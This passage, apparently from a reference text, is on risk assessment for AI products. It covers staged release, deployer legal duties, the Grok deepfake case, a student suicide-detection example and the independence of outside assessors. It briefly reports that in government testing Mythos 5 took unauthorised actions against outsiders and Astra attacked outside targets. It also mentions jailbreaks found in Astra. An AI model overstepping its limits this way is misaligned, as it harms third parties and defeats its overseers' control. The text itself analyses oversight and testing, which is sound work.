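A company that finds the risk too high rarely has to abandon the product. It can add safeguards and test again, although these may also block honest users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's protections might mistake legitimate work for misuse and interrupt even long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user might be able to review the flagged action, but for companies using the programming interface, the task would stop. Deployers that build on such a model need a plan for handling interrupted tasks.

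Removing a function is often cheaper and more reliable than filtering it. The pharmacy could leave prescription records out of its chatbot. This would make the product less useful, but the pharmacy could explain to anyone why the safeguard works.

A company can also limit access to the riskiest abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber tools while releasing the model widely. Or it can release the model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released progressively larger versions of its language model GPT-2 over about nine months, because it feared people would use the full model to produce misleading text. Staged release is useful only if the company decides beforehand what would make it stop. For the pharmacy, one dangerous answer about a child's medicine during the two-hundred-customer trial might be reason enough.

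A delay gives a company time to finish a safeguard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, which could last longer if the company's safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. News accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a postponed release and limits on employees' use of the model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic pushed back the training of its next generation of models.

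Amodei confirmed, in remarks quoted by Johnson, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough. The company had separately restricted internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help train the next one. According to Nolan, Amodei has proposed that the industry wait 60 to 90 days when a model is significantly more powerful.

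The value of a delay depends on the work done during it. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. These moves are better evidence of intent than the length of the pause.

### The withholding of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. People could use it to break into computers or to fix the flaws, and Anthropic wanted those fixing flaws to have it first.

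Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The partners were to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software before other people had tools this good.

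In terms of the worked example, Anthropic reduced the number of attempts because it had no safeguards it trusted to stop enough of them. It also considered the model's benefits, since withholding it entirely would have left the flaws in place for someone else to find. The drawback was that organisations outside the programme had to wait for others to supply the repairs.

Anthropic stated that its decision to hold back the model did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. The clearest case of a company holding back a finished model was therefore voluntary, and it came less than two months after Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

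In June Anthropic offered the next model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to invited organisations, while Fable 5, the same underlying model with added safeguards, went on general release. The public waited about two months, and for Fable 5 the safeguards replaced the vetting used in April. This sequence is reasonable, but its safety depends on how well the safeguards work, because anyone who gets round them has access to much the same abilities as a vetted customer.

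Vetting users keeps out people who might misuse a model, but it doesn't restrain the model itself. When AISI tested Mythos 5 in July, the model took unauthorised actions against outsiders, even though the testers were as trustworthy as any user could be.

### Can a company be trusted to withhold its own product?

A developer that withholds a model gives up sales, and the people who make the decision often own part of the company. Critics conclude that nobody should rely on such a company to stop itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments in February 2026, and that some now considered all AI companies' safety promises worthless. A commenter in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong recalled being told by Anthropic employees more than a dozen times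 that the policy bound the company. This is one person's memory, but it fits the wording Anthropic was still publishing in 2025.

OpenAI faces similar doubts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

Amodei replies that a careful company can benefit from being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. He also argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Investors, at least, didn't punish the November delay. Nolan reports that Anthropic's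 shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

This reply works better against the claim that companies never withhold anything than against the claim that they can't be relied on to. Mythos Preview and the November delay show that a company will sometimes hold a model back. But in both cases the company chose the terms and could end the restriction when it liked, and neither case shows what a company would do if a rival were about to take its customers. A company can also gain a good reputation by looking careful without being careful, unless outsiders can check. Anthropic's record evidently didn't persuade a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, which declared just before the company's stock market debut that it was not a safe AI lab.

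Anthropic's argument about competition is harder to dismiss. If only the careful company pauses, the public may get the same dangerous capability a few months later from someone with worse safeguards. This may be true, but the company would have reason to say it even if it were false. The argument is most convincing when the rival's model exists and outsiders can compare the safeguards. OpenAI's requirement that it first confirm the rival's release is better in this respect than a forecast of what competitors will do.

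Companies also point to checks on their own executives. Anthropic lets staff report breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and is not allowed to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. Its trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and METR's review in October 2026 was an early test of what outside review can add. These checks make it harder to hide a bad decision, but the chief executive can still make one, and the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

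California can legally hold OpenAI to its published promise, but OpenAI still decides what risk is unacceptable. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it. He now wants legislation barring developers from training or deploying new models until they have built safeguards to match.

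## Assessing a product built on another company's model

A deployer such as the pharmacy has to know how its supplier's model behaves with the pharmacy's own instructions, prescription records and customers, and the supplier has probably never tested that combination. The pharmacy doesn't have to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

### What the developer's documents cover

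A developer's documents are most useful for identifying weaknesses that appear in every product built on the model, such as poor results in one language or a tendency to give in when a user insists. The deployer can begin its own tests with those weaknesses.

| | What the developer may provide | What the deployer must examine |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Results by language or age group; forbidden uses | Who will turn up, including people the product isn't meant for |
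| Instructions and data | How well the model follows standing instructions | Whether the deployer's instructions hold in a long conversation, and whether its data are current |
| Tools | General tests of the model as an agent | What each connection lets the product read, change or send |
| Setting | Usually very little | What people do with an answer, and who is on duty when it is wrong |
| Updates | Version numbers and a list of changes | Whether the product still passes its tests on the new version |

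A deployer can weaken the developer's safeguards without meaning to. If the pharmacy tells the chatbot to keep every answer under fifty words, the chatbot may drop the advice to call an ambulance. The developer's test results would still be accurate, but only for the model without that instruction.

Later updates to the model can make the product less reliable, so where the supplier allows it, the pharmacy should stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one. It can test each version on the same 200 questions with known correct answers. This would almost certainly reveal a jump in the failure rate from 1% to 10%, but it could easily miss a rise to 3%, which means about six failures instead of two. The pharmacy should therefore include many more questions that test for potentially fatal errors.

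### The deployer's legal duties before launch

In the EU, the duty most likely to affect a deployer is to carry out a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which for the chatbot is normally the pharmacy. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example of when an assessment is required. The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures against them.

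If a high risk remains despite those measures, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the data-protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more in complex cases, and can pause these deadlines while it waits for information. It can also forbid the use. A pharmacy that discovers such a risk three months before launch may have to delay the launch unless it removes the risk, for instance by disconnecting the prescription records.

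The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online services that the European Commission has designated for having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these services to assess systemic risks every year and before launching a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT.

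In May 2026 the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out its preliminary view that Meta had not sufficiently examined specific tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as AI-generated endorsements by public figures. The risk had also stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

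Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental-rights assessment for some high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, private companies providing public services, and any organisation that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee the system and how people can complain, and then notify the authorities. They can reuse parts of a data-protection assessment. Like the other duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, this one starts on 2 December 2027.

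The AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than this reference does. A company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the "provider" of that product. If it sells a study assistant to schools, the schools are the deployers and would have to carry out any required Article 27 assessment.

In the United States, the duties vary by state. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was meant to require deployers to assess systems used for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers postponed it to 30 June 2026, and during 2026 the state moved to replace it with a narrower law that relies more on notices and human review. A deployer should check which text is in force before preparing an assessment under the 2024 version. Since January 2026, California's privacy rules have required larger businesses to assess certain uses of personal data before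 starting them, including automated decisions about jobs, housing and healthcare.

New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social or emotional needs. Neither law requires a full risk assessment, but both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. The pharmacy's chatbot probably falls outside California's law, which exempts customer service, but the law might cover a study assistant that chats about a student's day.

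### Grok's image editing on X

On 29 December 2025 the social network X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to The Independent, people could use it to remove someone's clothes or put them in a sexual pose. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical blocks on 14 January.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 that just over three million of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in 11 days were sexualised. The New York Times (2026) counted more conservatively and found at least 1.8 million posts that probably contained sexualised images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the group's figure of 23,000 images of children. This implies only about 100 such images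 in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the group estimated how many appeared to show children, and some may not meet the legal definition.

Regulators are asking whether X assessed these risks before the launch, as three laws may have required:

- Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, is examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service.
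- Under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the EU is investigating whether X prepared a special report on Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them.
- Under the GDPR, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is examining whether X complied with several duties, including the Article 35 assessment.

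X deployed Grok on its platform in 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). Yet Vergnolle found that X did not identify Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual risk reports. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. This argument is persuasive because people could use Grok without leaving X. X may still have assessed the new feature separately, so the Commission's question about a special report matters.

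The scenario was easy to foresee, and a tester could have checked it within a minute by uploading a photograph of a colleague and asking Grok to undress her. X added its main blocks 16 days after launch, so it could probably have had them ready by delaying the feature for a few weeks. But the blocks didn't fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

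The investigations have been slow. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and on 17 February announced a test of X and Grok using its own accounts (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on 14 October, with no findings. By then, after X fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography, Ofcom had dropped for now the duties on protecting children from harmful content and narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It promised another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue.

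The Commission opened its case on 26 January. It saw no need for immediate action because X was trying to correct its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. On 3 December, Vergnolle described the case as still undecided. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect that week, and she asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the old ones. Earlier enforcement would have helped more here, because the duty to assess applied before anybody had made an image.

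Ofcom has proposed ways to act faster. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) suggests letting the regulator order interim action in urgent cases, since it must currently go through a court.

### A study assistant for 200,000 teenagers

Suppose a company buys access to a model and builds a study assistant for 200,000 teenagers. The students will use it for algebra and essays, but some will also tell it that they want to die.

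In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the company should expect

200,000 × 0.0015 = 300 students a week.

A detector that finds 95% of 300 weekly cases misses 15 a week. Over a 40-week school year it would miss 600, although some students would be counted more than once.

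The true number could be quite different. OpenAI's figure covers people who use ChatGPT for all kinds of purposes, most of them adults. Teenagers may be more likely to have suicidal thoughts but less likely to confide in a homework tool when they think their teachers can read the conversations. OpenAI also counted only the conversations its own methods recognised, and not all 200,000 students will use the assistant every week. At a third of OpenAI's rate the detector would miss 5 students a week, and at three times the rate it would miss 45. The company should plan for the higher number until it has its own data.

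False alarms are a problem too. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of the other students, it produces about 2,000 false alerts a week alongside 285 real ones, so only one alert in eight is genuine. Spending ten minutes on each alert would take about 380 hours a week, the work of ten full-time counsellors. A company that has budgeted for one counsellor could review only about a tenth of the alerts, so it doesn't have a working safeguard even if its detector is good.

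The company also can't easily find out how many students its detector misses. Only about one in 13,000 of the students without an alert would be a missed case, so reading a few hundred of their conversations at random would almost certainly find none. Instead, the company can have clinicians write test conversations in the language teenagers use. By the rule of three, a detector would need to catch every one of at least 60 independent examples to support a miss rate below 5%, and the result would apply to real students only if they express themselves in similar ways.

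A student the detector misses was often in danger before opening the app. The product can increase that danger by, for example, describing a method or agreeing that nobody would care, or because the student talks to it instead of to a person. The company therefore has to test the assistant's replies as well as the detector. If the replies are safe in 90% of missed cases, one or two students a week get neither an alert nor a safe reply. The number could be higher, because the model may also misread an indirect remark that the detector misses.

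The finished assessment might contain the following entries. All the limits are illustrative.

| Harm | Safeguard | Residual risk | Owner | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student planning suicide gets no help, or a harmful reply | Detector, tested crisis replies, a counsellor on call | About 15 missed alerts a week at OpenAI's rate | Head of student safety | Any reply that gives a method or encourages self-harm; more than 5% missed in the monthly test |
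| An alert exposes a student to a violent parent | A counsellor reads every alert before contacting anyone | About 2,000 false alerts a week; counsellors misjudge some homes | Lead counsellor | Any contact with a family before a counsellor's review; urgent alerts waiting over 15 minutes |
| A student relies on the assistant for company | Schoolwork only, no invented personality, reminders to stop | Some students will still treat it as a friend | Product manager | More than 1% of students spend over an hour a day on other subjects |
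| The assistant teaches something false | Answers drawn from approved textbooks; teachers check a sample | Errors in topics the teachers didn't check | Head of curriculum | Errors in more than 2% of sampled answers |

Here "stop" means switching off open conversation while the exercises keep running. The company needs to build that switch before launch, and each owner must be allowed to use it without asking the sales director.

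Adding a feature could also change the legal duties. Under the AI Act, systems that evaluate what students have learned are high-risk. That category probably includes an assistant that grades essays for schools, but not one that only explains algebra.

### Utah's staged launch of AI prescribing

A company can also start with close human supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* (October 2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Oversight loosens at two points:

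| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the prescriptions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The biggest change comes at patient 101, because from then on the physician can only discover a mistake, not prevent it. Even after 500 patients without an error, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.6% on the error rate.

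That seems reasonable for acne creams, because most mistakes would cause irritation rather than lasting injury, but it would be far too high for a blood thinner. Even with acne creams, some patients need special attention. For example, doctors generally avoid retinoid creams in pregnancy, and the first 100 patients may include nobody who is pregnant. Testers could fill that gap with invented patients.

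A deployer that copies this design should require good results as well as a set number of patients. The pharmacy could have a pharmacist approve the chatbot's first 100 answers about doses before they are sent, and switch to reviewing answers after they are sent only if none of those 100 needed a serious correction. It should also return to prior approval after a serious error or a change of model.

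### Who is responsible for a gap between developer and deployer

Gaps often arise because each company assumes the other has dealt with a risk. The developer of the study assistant's model may expect deployers to add a detector for suicidal users, while the deployer believes the model already has one. Both could then write honest assessments that don't mention the missing detector.

From the user's point of view, the deployer is usually responsible, whether or not it bought the software from another company. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

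Regulators can't always act against both companies. Musk controls both X and xAI, yet Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom found that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the Grok case. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports Ofcom's warning that the law limits its powers over standalone chatbots. Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2026), is investigating both companies, because data-protection law covers Grok's development as well as its deployment. So the developer could be penalised for the same images under one British law but not under another.

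A new EU Product Liability Directive will soon make it simpler for people injured by a defective product to claim compensation. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Someone harmed by the study assistant could sue the company that built it and, if the defect was in the model, the model's developer too. When both are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from either. How the companies then split the cost depends partly on their contract.

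The fairest division of responsibility assigns each risk to the company that can detect and change it. The developer should answer for flaws that appear in every product built on its model, such as encouraging self-harm under ordinary instructions, and for failing to report them. The deployer should answer for its instructions, data, tools and choice of users. If it fine-tunes the model, it should also repeat the safety tests whose results fine-tuning could invalidate. Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer knew of a weakness and mentioned it on page 180 of a system card. A large deployer can reasonably be expected to find that sentence, but a developer that sells to small businesses should tell them directly.

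### What a small deployer can reasonably do

A company with ten employees can't repeat OpenAI's tests or negotiate much with its supplier, but it can choose a product narrow enough to check, such as a chatbot that only shows official leaflets.

It can then spend its limited time on the two or three scenarios that could seriously hurt someone. At a small pharmacy, a pharmacist, a Polish speaker and a parent might need only a week to try a few hundred questions, including ones nobody wants a customer to ask.

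Before buying, the company should ask the supplier how much notice it gives of model changes, whom to call after an incident, whether it has tested the model with minors and which safeguards the customer must add. If the supplier won't say which safeguards to add, the company should assume it must provide all of them. After launch, the company needs a button for reporting bad answers, somebody who reads the reports every day and a way to switch the chatbot off. If nobody can answer urgent alerts overnight, it should close the open chat during those hours and show emergency numbers instead.

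## When an outside assessor should do the work

Every company should assess its own product, because its staff know how it works and can fix what they find. It should also bring in an outside assessor when a failure could cause serious or lasting harm. But an assessor who depends on the company for the next contract may be little more independent than an employee, so it matters who chooses and pays them.

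### Four possible assessors

A company can have a system assessed by its own staff, a contractor, an independent body or a government institute. Here an independent body means an organisation, often a nonprofit, whose access or income the company can't cut off over an unwelcome finding.

| | Own staff | Paid contractor | Independent body with protected access | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
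| Knowledge | Know the design and past failures | Has specialist skills, but sees what the client shows it | Can compare developers, but needs time to learn each system | May know of secret threats; may lack staff |
| Independence | Lowest | Weak if it needs the next contract | High | High towards the company, lower towards ministers |
| Speed | Fastest | Fast once both sides sign | Slower | Slow without a standing agreement |
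| Cost to the company | Salaries | A fee | Staff time, perhaps a share of the funding | Mostly staff time |
| Secrecy | Fewest people learn the details | Relies on a contract | Needs strong security of its own | Can often handle classified material |
| Public trust | Low | Low to moderate | High if it can publish | Depends on the government |

Insiders often know best where to look for weaknesses. Four hired companies found no jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI later found jailbreaks through its own searches, which could draw on inside information.

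Outside assessors are more likely to question the test itself. Because AISI built its own test, it saw Astra attack outside targets. An assessor who only reran OpenAI's test would probably have confirmed the reassuring result.

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, but it may still be careless or understaffed. AISI's own exercise in July let a model act against strangers, and the EU began enforcement with a small evaluation unit. An independent body with protected access seems the best general choice for the most dangerous systems, with a government institute for subjects such as weapons. A contractor may be enough for a pharmacy if the pharmacy can't make the fee depend on the result.

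### The EU Code's rule on external evaluators

By default, Appendix 3.5 of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a developer might need outside evaluators to test for cyberattack risks but not for manipulation.

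Although the developer appoints the evaluator, the evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. The definition doesn't specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from one developer. A single fee would probably be acceptable, but an evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would be hard to call independent.

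A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This requires that the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and that no known difference in design or safeguards materially raises the risk. The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already passed a full assessment.

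The exception has weaker safeguards when the reference model is old. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it, provided the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The developer also makes the comparison itself, using "light-weight" benchmarks. If the reference model later stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

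A developer is also excused if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier worked example, that could mean requiring a twentyfold safety margin instead of a tenfold one. But the Code doesn't specify how large the allowance must be, so a developer could comply with a very small one.

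The rule is also used to assess companies that never accepted it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the external testing of eight developers with the rule. One of them, Meta, refused to sign the Code.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Under the AI Act, whether a high-risk system needs an outside assessor depends on the type of product. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess their own systems, but others may need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale.

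The European Commission's *Article 43*, which shows the wording before the 2026 amendments, sets out the rule for biometric systems such as face recognition. A provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may either assess itself or use a notified body. If it has applied only part of the standards, or if none exist, it must use a notified body. When the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body.

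AI inside a regulated product is subject to that product's rules. If the pharmacy's chatbot counted as a medical device that needed assessment by a notified body, the same body would also check it against the AI Act's requirements. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this check to the provider's quality management system, its internal procedures for design, testing and correction. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

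This division is easy to apply, but it only loosely matches the severity of the possible harm. A faulty recruitment tool could reject thousands of qualified people without any outsider having examined it. The Commission can require providers of such systems to use notified bodies, but it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether enough bodies are available. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that member states had been late in setting up their arrangements for conformity assessment.

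Except for systems used in police or immigration work, a provider that needs a notified body to assess a biometric system may choose any notified body. A strict body could therefore lose customers to a lenient one.

### How Gujarat changed its pollution auditors

Factory auditors have the same conflict of interest, and economists have measured its effects. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. An audit firm may serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

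*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these rules had not prevented cheating. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At the lower price, auditors often can't have taken all the measurements.

The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, covering 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

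- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

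Auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit under the old system and roughly 5% under the new one, a reduction of about 80%. The cheating was most obvious for particles in chimney smoke. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of factories were above the limit, whereas independent checks found 59%. These auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, where only 19% of the independent readings fell.

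Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest firms.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories released less into the water. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1%. The share of readings within the limit barely rose.

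Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but they hadn't randomised its timing.

They also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

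According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the researchers later promoted the Gujarat findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency.

### What applies to AI

The Code lets the developer appoint its evaluator, much as Gujarat's factories appointed their auditors. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a regulator could choose the assessor and set the fee. This would remove an assessor's reason to build a reputation for leniency.

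Random rechecks would also work for AI. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and someone repeats a random fifth of all readings, the chance of repeating at least one false reading is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

A second assessor could likewise repeat a random fifth of an AI assessor's tests. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the two assessors should compare failure rates over many runs rather than single answers.

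Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A pollution auditor uses standard methods to measure a known substance against a legal limit. No such limit exists for a chatbot's dangerous answers, and two competent assessors may test for them in different ways. An honest assessor may still miss a failure, and better incentives only partly solve that problem.

Random assignment requires interchangeable assessors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, but far fewer organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Gujarat's factories also had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had punished polluters by cutting off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. An AI assessor's report will have less effect if nobody can act on it.

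Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid can corrupt their findings, but we can't assume that the same changes would produce an 80% improvement in AI.

### What experts expect from outside audits

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 303 specialists which measures would reduce large-scale risks, and 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk, then chose the ten that they thought would work best together. These four were the most popular:

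| Measure | Chose it among their ten | Agreed that it would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits before release | 64% | 62–87% |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 55% | 70–91% |
| Whistleblower protections | 54% | 66–75% |
| Risk assessments before release | 53% | 70–86% |

Support for audits was highest for weapons and other serious threats to public safety, and lowest for harm to democratic processes. This pattern is plausible because an assessor can test a model's knowledge of viruses before release but can hardly test its effect on an election two years later. Several respondents also doubted that companies would judge their own products fairly.

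The ranking is somewhat uncertain. Audits and incident reports are only seven respondents apart, and only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry. The survey also measured opinions about effectiveness and largely left out cost.

The researchers told survey respondents to assume that each measure was compulsory, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Gujarat's old audits were compulsory but badly executed. The survey therefore supports good outside audits, but it doesn't show that a rushed outside audit is better than a careful internal one.

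### Objections to outside assessment

There are too few qualified assessors to examine every product, which is a good reason to send them to the most dangerous products first. Better pay can attract more assessors. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new system than it needed. The supply of AI assessors will grow more slowly, because the Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate or three years of relevant work. The Digital Omnibus may help a little by letting organisations apply once for authorisation under both the AI Act and certain product laws.

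Outside testing can also leak dangerous knowledge. An assessor who learns how to get weapons instructions out of a model becomes another person who could misuse or leak them. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have security procedures, and a developer can reduce the risk further by keeping the tests on its own computers. A government institute with vetted staff may be the safest choice for weapons testing. Most products hardly raise this problem. For example, a pharmacist who checks the doses a model recommends learns nothing dangerous.

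Using an outside assessor can also delay release. The Code suggests that 20 business days, or about four weeks, are enough for most evaluations. OpenAI took roughly that long between its first warning about Astra's cyber abilities and general release, so a full evaluation need not have delayed the model much. An assessor can start on an earlier version while the developer is still testing, then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

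Some critics worry that an outside check will make people feel safer than they are. Gujarat's regulator knew that the audits were unreliable and treated its review of them largely as a formality. But a customer who reads "independently tested" on a pharmacy's website doesn't know how reliable the test was. The assessor's report should therefore state which version was tested, which harms were examined and which were left out, and the company shouldn't claim more than that in its advertising.

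Outside checks are harder for small companies to afford. Suppose a check costs €20,000. A pharmacy whose chatbot has 240,000 conversations a year would pay about 8 cents per conversation, but a company with a tenth as many would pay about 83 cents. The smaller company can limit the check to its worst scenarios or share an assessor with similar companies. Small developers that sign the Code can also ask the AI Office for support. If a company can't afford to check a function that could kill someone, it should remove the function.

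### A rule for choosing

Five features help a company decide whether an outside assessor should do the work. The cut-offs below are a matter of judgement, but a company that sets them before testing can't easily change them to suit the result.

1. If a single failure could kill or permanently injure someone, an outsider should examine the scenarios in which that could happen.
2. If no failure is that severe, an outsider should still examine the product when at least two of these apply: the company couldn't undo the harm, many users are vulnerable, or nobody has experience with a similar product.
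3. If the people making the decision would lose a lot of money or miss an announced date, someone else should choose the assessor, and the fee shouldn't depend on the findings.
4. If a failure could harm many people and the company couldn't withdraw the product, the assessor should be an independent body with protected access, joined by a government institute where the risk involves weapons or major cyberattacks.

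| | Furniture shop's delivery chatbot | Pharmacy's chatbot | Advanced model with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | A missed delivery | A fatal dose | Possibly many deaths |
| Irreversibility | The shop can refund the customer | The pharmacy can switch it off, but can't undo an overdose | The developer can't recall the weights |
| Vulnerable users | Few | Sick people, parents of small children, some teenagers | Anyone, including people who never use it |
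| Novelty | Low | Moderate | High |
| Commercial pressure | Low | An announced launch date | Competition with other developers |
| Who should assess it | Own staff | Own staff and outside specialists | Own staff, an independent body and a government institute |

The furniture shop can ask an employee from another team to test the chatbot with a hundred questions. It should apply the rule again if the chatbot becomes able to take payments or open customers' accounts.

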